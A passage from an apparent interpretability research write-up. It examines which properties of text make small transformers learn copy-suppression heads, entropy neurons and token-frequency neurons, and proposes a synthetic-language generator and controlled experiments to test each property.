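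Whether suppression depends on copying therefore remains open. Testing this would require changing when copying develops, which *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) shows is possible. Giving no weight to tokens that complete a repeated pattern almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming in a small language model. Giving these tokens extra weight made induction heads form earlier and more strongly, and models often developed three of them instead of one or two.

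### Toy models that avoid recent letters

One researcher trained very small transformers on 24-letter sequences, each a random block of six letters repeated four times. Some heads, which the researcher called anti-induction heads, learned to attend to the last few letters and lower those letters' scores.

This language has the property the calculation requires. After the first block, the next letter always matches the letter six places before it. Each of the five letters in between has only a 1/26 chance of matching, because the block would have to contain the same letter twice. The reliability of copying therefore varies sharply with distance, which a model can easily use.

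The two models tested had learned to suppress recent letters, which are usually wrong predictions, and did so even where those letters were correct. On sequences whose blocks consisted of doubled letters, such as AABBCC, the loss rose to 2.31, compared with 1.24 and 1.40 for the two models on ordinary sequences.

These heads suppress letters that appeared recently, and the researcher did not find that this depended on what the model was predicting. They are therefore not copy-suppression heads in the sense used for GPT-2 Small. The clearest examples were in a one-layer model, which has no earlier heads whose predictions they could correct. The result still shows that heads can learn to suppress tokens in a language with only 26 equally common symbols.

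The toy models also bear on the shared-weights theory. Their direct path from the input letter to the output learned to lower the current letter's score. A model without LayerNorm that used one matrix for both input and output could not do this, because the path's contribution to that score would be a squared length, which is never negative. The toy models must therefore have used separate matrices, and they developed suppressing heads anyway.

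### Burstiness

Burstiness makes copying useful to a model, so it can lead to the predictions that a suppressor corrects. But burstiness alone does not make copying less reliable in some contexts than in others. In the earlier example, where each document draws uniformly from its own 100 tokens, a token that has appeared is equally likely at every later position. A copier with a fixed strength can capture this, so a suppressor would not improve the predictions.

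Burstiness in natural text varies by word. A mention of "Kennedy" raises the chance of another far more than a mention of "except" does. This alone may not require a suppressor, because a copier can learn to copy some words more strongly than others. A better reason is that writers tend to wait before reusing a word, so copying it too soon hurts prediction even when the word is likely to return later. But a copier might learn to account for distance too. Burstiness should favour a separate suppressor most when the information that copying would be wrong becomes available only after the copier has acted.

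Copy suppression may be worth learning even if tokens aren't bursty. A language could space each token evenly but repeat pairs of tokens within a document, so that copying the second token of a pair improves a model's predictions. If another cue showed when a different token would follow the first, the model would have a reason to suppress the copy.

### Zipfian frequencies

When token frequencies are unequal, copying is more useful for some tokens than for others, because common words recur largely by chance. A copier can learn this difference from the token's identity, as with "Kennedy" and "except".

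The letters in the toy sequences and the numbers in the standard lists were equally or almost equally common, and heads that suppress tokens formed in both cases, so suppression in a broad sense doesn't require Zipfian frequencies. No one has tested whether heads that respond to an earlier prediction require them. Zipfian frequencies could still have an indirect effect by helping models learn to copy when repetition is barely frequent and reliable enough.

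### Vocabulary size

Vocabulary size may influence which kind of suppression a model learns. If a model considers V tokens equally likely and rules one out, it saves log₂(V/(V − 1)) bits. This is 0.26 bits with six tokens, but only 0.00003 bits with GPT-2's 50,257. The researcher who trained the letter models similarly guessed that ruling out letters helped because the models had four heads and only six letters to choose from.

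If the model gives a wrong token a probability of 30%, however, removing that token saves 0.51 bits regardless of vocabulary size. In a small vocabulary, a head can reduce the loss by lowering the probability of every recent token. In a large one, it has to pick out the few tokens that the model is wrongly predicting, as L10H7 does. A large vocabulary might therefore favour copy suppression over a general avoidance of recent tokens, but it would not create the need for suppression.

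### Uncertainty that varies

Copy suppression is worth learning only if the reliability of copying varies between contexts. Suppose some contexts have two likely continuations and others have twenty, but copying is equally reliable in all of them. A model would benefit from adjusting its confidence in the other tokens, but it should give the copied token the same probability in every context.

An entropy neuron can sometimes correct a model's confidence even when the reliability of copying varies. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the copied one is right 90% of the time in some contexts and 60% in others. The copied token should rank first in both, so dividing both logits by the same number is enough to give the right probabilities in each context. If the copied token is right only 5% of the time in the second kind of context, the other token should rank first there. An entropy neuron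 can't make that change because it leaves the ranking unchanged. The model then needs a component that acts on the copied token in particular, such as a more selective copier or a suppressing head.

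## How could a synthetic language test each property separately?

To test whether a property of text produces a confidence component, an experimenter needs two languages that differ in that property and little else. Several existing generators come close to allowing this, but none lets the experimenter independently set token frequencies, the reliability of repetition in each context, and the uncertainty of each context.

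### Pairs that belong to a single sequence

*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) starts from a bigram table, which gives the probability of each next token given the current one, for a vocabulary of 65 characters. For every sequence, the generator also picks a few trigger tokens and assigns an output token to each. It always places the assigned output after a trigger and otherwise draws the next token from the table. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) compares such pairs to "Avada" and "Kedavra" in texts about Harry Potter, and notes that sequences from a bigram table alone often lack the consistent repetition that induction heads need.

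The reliability of copying already varies in this source, because a model has to infer which tokens are triggers. If 5 of the 65 characters are triggers with random outputs, and a pair appears that has a 0.1% probability in the table, then by Bayes' rule its first character has about a 56% chance of being a trigger. If the same pair appears again, the chance rises to 99.9%. However, the source has no separate setting for this variation. The paper's simplified transformer also leaves out LayerNorm, so it could not contain a working entropy neuron.

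### Processes that reuse their own words

Other generators produce unequal frequencies by copying from their own output. In *A Yule-Simon process with memory*, Cattuto, Loreto and Servedio describe Simon's process, in which each step adds a new word with a fixed probability p and otherwise copies a word chosen uniformly from the text so far. The table shows three steps with p = 0.1.

| Text so far | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Chance of a new word | Outcome |
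|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B A | 60% | 30% | – | 10% | Copies A |
| A B A A | 67.5% | 22.5% | – | 10% | Adds C |
| A B A A C | 54% | 18% | 18% | 10% | Copies C |

Words that are already common get copied more often, so the frequencies become Zipfian, with an exponent of 1 − p, where p is the probability that the next word is new. Changing p therefore changes both the exponent and the rate at which new words appear. With p at 0.1, a million-word text would contain about 100,000 different words, and the vocabulary would keep growing in proportion to the text. *Long-Range Correlation Underlying Childhood Language and Generative Models* (Tanaka-Ishii, 2017) reports that the vocabulary of *Les Misérables* grows more slowly, roughly as the text's length to the power of 0.67.

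*Assessing Language Models with Scaling Properties* (2018) discusses the Pitman-Yor process alongside Simon's. In the Pitman-Yor process, new words become less frequent as the text grows. After t words, of which K are distinct, the next word is new with probability (aK + b)/(t + b). A word that has occurred n times comes next with probability (n − a)/(t + b). If a is 0.5 and b is 1, the chance of a new word after the sequence A B A A C is 42%. After 10,000 words, of which 225 are distinct, it is 1.1%.

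Tanaka-Ishii found that the gaps between rare words were correlated over long distances in text generated by Simon's process, as in literature, but not in text generated by the Pitman-Yor process. The gaps were also uncorrelated in text sampled from a bigram table of *Les Misérables*, so even a bigram table taken from real text does not make words cluster over long distances.

For a language model, how far back the process copies from matters more. Once a Simon process has produced a million words, only 0.006% of its copies come from the last 64, so a 64-token context would contain almost no informative repetition. Cattuto and colleagues' version copies a word from i steps back with probability proportional to 1/(τ + i), where τ is a constant. When τ is 0, about a third of the copies come from the last 64 words.

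But favouring recent words also changes word frequencies. Cattuto and colleagues found that the chance of copying a word then grows more slowly than the word's count, although the resulting distribution is easy to mistake for Simon's. *A short-ranged memory model with preferential growth* (2017) limits copying to a finite window to produce bursts, and reports a different frequency exponent from the other two versions.

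### Sentences with adjustable uncertainty

*TRACE for Tracking the Emergence of Semantic Representations in Transformers* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) introduces ABSynth, a generator that builds sentences from frames such as agent, verb and theme. Its vocabulary has 9,000 words, and each slot in a frame has a target uncertainty of 0.5 to 1.5 bits, 1.5 to 3 bits, or 3 to 4.5 bits. An experimenter could use these targets to compare a model's confidence with the intended uncertainty at each slot.

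The published corpus is less suitable for studying confidence components. Its description lists no setting for repetition, and the models read only 16 tokens at a time, a length at which Aoyama and colleagues found no induction heads in models trained on natural text. If each training sequence holds one sentence, a model sees each of the 20,000 training sentences about 190 times in 30,000 steps, and a model that memorised them would have much less to gain from hedging.

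The printed formula for word frequencies gives the word at rank i a weight of 1/i^1.05 plus random noise, apparently with a standard deviation of 0.05. From about the 18th word onwards, that standard deviation is larger than the Zipfian term, so many of the weights would be negative. The software presumably does something different, so anyone who reuses it would need to count the words it produces to find their actual frequencies.

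The table compares these sources with the generator that Aoyama and colleagues used to study induction heads.

| Source | Token frequencies | Repetition within the context | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger pairs | Follow from the bigram table | Certain after triggers | Follows from the bigram table |
| Simon and Pitman-Yor | Tied to the arrival of new words | Mostly by chance in a long text | Nearly constant in a long text |
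| Recency-weighted copying | Change with the weighting | Adjustable | Depends on recent words |
| ABSynth | Adjustable | No setting | Adjustable for each slot |
| Aoyama and colleagues | Adjustable | Adjustable, but equally reliable for every token | Only the average is adjustable |

### A proposed generator

This proposed generator combines these ideas but has not been tested. It produces sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 10,000 ordinary tokens and four markers. Each sequence opens with two randomly chosen markers. One, either SHARP or LOOSE, sets how predictable the tokens are. The other, either REPEAT or FRESH, sets whether pairs of tokens tend to recur.

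The first ordinary token comes from u, a Zipfian unigram distribution with an exponent of 1. After that, the generator looks at the current token, x, and chooses the next one as follows:

1. If x occurred earlier in the sequence, the generator copies the token that followed it last time with probability ρ, which is 0.6 after REPEAT and 0 after FRESH.
2. If it hasn't copied a pair, it picks one of the sequence's earlier ordinary tokens at random with probability κ, which is 0.2. This is Simon's copying rule, restarted for each sequence.
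3. If it has done neither, it draws from u with probability λ, which is 0.1 after SHARP and 0.8 after LOOSE. Otherwise it draws from the row for x in a transition table, s.

The experimenter fills s with random numbers, most of them small, and then repeatedly rescales its rows and columns until drawing from s leaves the overall frequencies equal to u. The setting λ only mixes in more of u, so it barely affects those frequencies. Copying pairs shifts them slightly, because copying happens more often after common tokens. The experimenter could measure this shift in a trial run and correct for it.

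A ten-token sample might be SHARP REPEAT 41 7 902 41 7 15 902 41, where each number is a token's frequency rank. The table shows where the ordinary tokens came from.

| Position | Token | How the generator chose it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41 | Drew it from u |
| 4 | 7 | Drew it from the row for 41 |
| 5 | 902 | Drew it from the row for 7 |
| 6 | 41 | Picked an earlier token |
| 7 | 7 | Copied the pair 41 7 |
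| 8 | 15 | Drew it from the row for 7, instead of copying 902 |
| 9 | 902 | Picked an earlier token |
| 10 | 41 | Copied the pair 902 41 |

The generator allows immediate repetition, such as 7 7. Aoyama and colleagues' generator forbids it and never reuses a token in the first half of a sequence, so training on it rewards a head that lowers the score of every earlier token. An experiment on copy suppression should avoid rewarding this behavior by accident.

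### The best possible prediction

Because the experimenter knows every setting, the correct probability of any next token y is a formula:

P(y) = ρ[y = z] + (1 − ρ)(κn(y)/t + (1 − κ)(λu(y) + (1 − λ)s(y | x)))

Here z is the token that followed the previous occurrence of x, and [y = z] is 1 if y is that token and 0 otherwise. The sequence has t ordinary tokens so far, and n(y) of them are y. If x has not occurred before, ρ is 0.

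At position 8 of the sample, x is 7 and z is 902. Suppose u and s together give 902 a probability of 1%. The correct probability is 62% after REPEAT and 4.8% after FRESH. A model that ignored the marker would do best by assigning 33%, but its loss would be about 0.3 bits higher each time. An entropy neuron can't make this adjustment alone, because the top-ranked token usually changes.

In natural text, researchers can only check a model's confidence on average, by testing whether tokens it gives a probability of 90% occur 90% of the time, so overconfidence in some contexts can cancel underconfidence in others. In a synthetic language, they know the correct distribution at each position and can measure the error there as the KL divergence between that distribution and the model's. Bietti and colleagues compared their model with the true bigram source in this way.

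KL divergence doesn't distinguish overconfidence from other errors, so the experimenter can also multiply all the logits by a number m, chosen to bring the prediction as close as possible to the correct distribution. If m is below 1, the model is overconfident. For example, if the correct probabilities are 70% and 30% and the model gives 90% and 10%, m is 0.39. Ablating an entropy neuron that reduces the model's confidence should lower m.

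The formula also lets the experimenter remove one source of noise by averaging the loss over all possible next tokens, weighted by their correct probabilities, instead of using only the token the generator produced. This matters because the effects may be small, as with GPT-2 Small's main copy-suppression head.

### What each change should do

The predictions in the table follow from the derivations about each component, and they assume that training produces components that would be useful. The only certain prediction is that token-frequency neurons cannot exist when token frequencies are equal.

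| Change | Entropy neurons | Token-frequency neurons | Copy-suppression heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Form, because the same token needs different confidence after SHARP and LOOSE | Form, because LOOSE calls for predictions closer to u | May form, because the reliability of copying varies |
| Equal frequencies | Form, because LOOSE still calls for flatter predictions | Absent, because there is no frequency direction | May form, because reliability still varies |
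| 1,000 tokens instead of 10,000 | Form, because uncertainty still varies | Weaker, because a uniform fallback costs 1.7 extra nats instead of 2.6 | May form, because reliability still varies |
| No random reuse (κ = 0) | Form, because λ still varies | Form, because λ still varies | May form, because copying pairs does not require other burstiness |
| No copying of pairs (ρ = 0) | Form, because λ still varies | Form, because λ still varies | Absent, because random reuse follows the same rule everywhere |
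| Equal reliability (ρ = 0.3 throughout) | Form, because λ still varies | Form, because λ still varies | Absent, because one strength of copying suits both markers |
| Equal uncertainty (λ = 0.45 throughout) | Weaker, because only copying still changes the right level of confidence | Weaker or absent, because every context mixes in the same share of u | May form, because reliability still varies |

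A model trained on the unchanged language could still lack token-frequency neurons, because entropy neurons and fixed offsets might do the same job. Scarce evidence would also do little to encourage these neurons by the end of a long run, since even the rarest token would occur about 10,000 times in a billion tokens.

The predictions for copy suppression are the least certain because a copying head could learn to copy less after FRESH. To make this harder, a variant of the language could replace the REPEAT or FRESH marker with two symbols and repeat pairs only if the symbols match. The model would have to compare the symbols first, so an early copying head might run before the result is available. If suppressing heads formed only in this variant, that would support the idea that they correct copying heads that lack information.

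### Keeping the other properties fixed

Most of these changes also alter another property of the language. Giving tokens equal frequencies, for example, removes nearly all chance repetition. With κ at 0.2, the last token of a sequence in the Zipfian language has occurred before about 45% of the time, if we ignore copied pairs. To match this rate with equal frequencies, the experimenter would have to raise κ to about 0.44.

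That restores the amount of repetition but makes it more informative. One earlier occurrence among 60 tokens would add 0.74 percentage points to a token's probability after FRESH, up from 0.33. No value of κ can match both the amount of repetition and how informative it is, so the experimenter should train models with κ at 0.2 and at 0.44 to check whether the results depend on the choice.

Equal frequencies also make u less predictable, though a smaller λ after LOOSE can offset this on average. A study of confidence needs to match more than the average. When Aoyama and colleagues tuned their tables to a target entropy, the optimiser often met it by giving a single token most of the probability in each row, and they had to add a penalty to prevent this. Their target also applied to the table, not to the sequences after the generator had forced pairs to repeat. With the formula for P(y), an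 experimenter can compare the full range of uncertainty in the finished sequences.

Reducing the vocabulary from 10,000 tokens to 1,000 raises the chance that two independent tokens match from 1.7% to 2.9%, which a slightly smaller κ can offset. It also reduces the penalty for falling back to a uniform prediction. A larger Zipf exponent would restore that penalty but cause more chance repetition. The model's width has to stay well below 1,000, or the smaller vocabulary would also automatically leave unused directions for entropy neurons.

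Turning off random reuse by setting κ to 0 also leaves fewer opportunities to copy pairs, because a pair can only repeat after its first token has recurred. Raising ρ would restore the number of copied pairs but would make each one more reliable, and reliability matters more than frequency for induction heads. Keeping ρ fixed and generating longer sequences is probably safer, as long as the comparison language's sequences are the same length.

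### Controls

The architecture and training settings should be identical in every condition. The models need LayerNorm, MLPs, separate embedding and unembedding matrices, and newly generated data throughout training. Each component should be tested as researchers have tested it in real models, using ablations with LayerNorm's divisor or the frequency direction held fixed, and a check that a head's attention follows the model's predictions and lowers the predicted token's score.

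Running these tests on untrained models shows what they find when a model has learned nothing. Aljaafari and colleagues trained classifiers on the internal vectors of untrained models, and the classifiers performed at or near chance. But the classifier for repeated names in *Detection Without Suppression* did well even on a model with random weights, so an experimenter can't assume that a classifier will do poorly on an untrained model.

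Models trained on shuffled data provide a stricter comparison. Shuffling the ordinary tokens across the whole corpus preserves their frequencies but makes each one almost independent of its context, so the right level of confidence no longer varies. Shuffling them only within each sequence also preserves which tokens occur together. A component that appears after the within-sequence shuffle but not the corpus-wide one probably depends on tokens recurring within a sequence, not on their order.

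Comparison components should resemble the ones under test. When Stolfo and colleagues switched off induction heads to see how an entropy neuron responded, they compared the induction heads with others from the same layers that were also usually inactive. Heads chosen at random could have differed from the induction heads in other ways.

The experimenter should fix the thresholds before training the main models. Aoyama and colleagues simulated random attention to find how high a head could score by chance. At the 1% level, the threshold was 0.72 for a context of four tokens and 0.16 for sixteen, so one threshold would not have suited both. If a final layer has 1,024 neurons, about ten will pass a 1% test by chance, so a better rule is to require a score higher than the best neuron's in any of the untrained or shuffled-data models.

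Three random seeds per language are too few to test whether a property matters. If a property had no effect on a component, the probability that the component would appear in every run with the property and in no run without it, or the reverse, would be 10% with three runs of each language, 0.8% with five and 0.2% with six. The table has 18 comparisons (six changes and three components), so a 5% overall error rate requires a threshold of about 0.3% for each. Meeting it takes six runs per language, or 42 models, not counting the controls and compensated versions. Each run should also have its own random transition table, so that the result doesn't depend on one unusual table.

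Finally, the experiment needs models trained on natural text for comparison. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych, 2026) compared 17-million-parameter models trained on synthetic data with OLMo-1B, which is about 60 times larger. Here, the natural-text models should have the same size, vocabulary size, context length and number of training tokens as the models trained on the synthetic language. If the natural-text models also lack a confidence component, its absence from the other models is not evidence that the synthetic language lacks a necessary property.

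### What a two-layer model can show

Two-layer models take little compute to train and can form induction heads, but they are a poor test of copy suppression. Their induction heads have to be in the second layer, so no later head can suppress those heads' predictions. If copy-suppression heads failed to form, the cause could be the model's depth rather than the language.

A two-layer model could still learn a narrower form of copy suppression, in which a head in the first layer raises the scores of tokens that have already occurred and a head in the second lowers them again. If no such pair formed, that would be evidence that the arrangement doesn't lower the loss on this language, or doesn't lower it enough for training to find it. Testing whether models learn to suppress the predictions of induction heads requires at least three layers.

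Neurons don't have this problem, because the last MLP comes after the last attention layer. If two-layer models formed entropy neurons when trained on natural text but not when trained on the synthetic language, the language would probably lack something that models of that size need to form them. Deeper models might still form them on the same data, for instance because they have more heads that make confident predictions. A positive result in two-layer models would be easier to interpret, because it would show that the language is sufficient for entropy neurons to form in at least one architecture.
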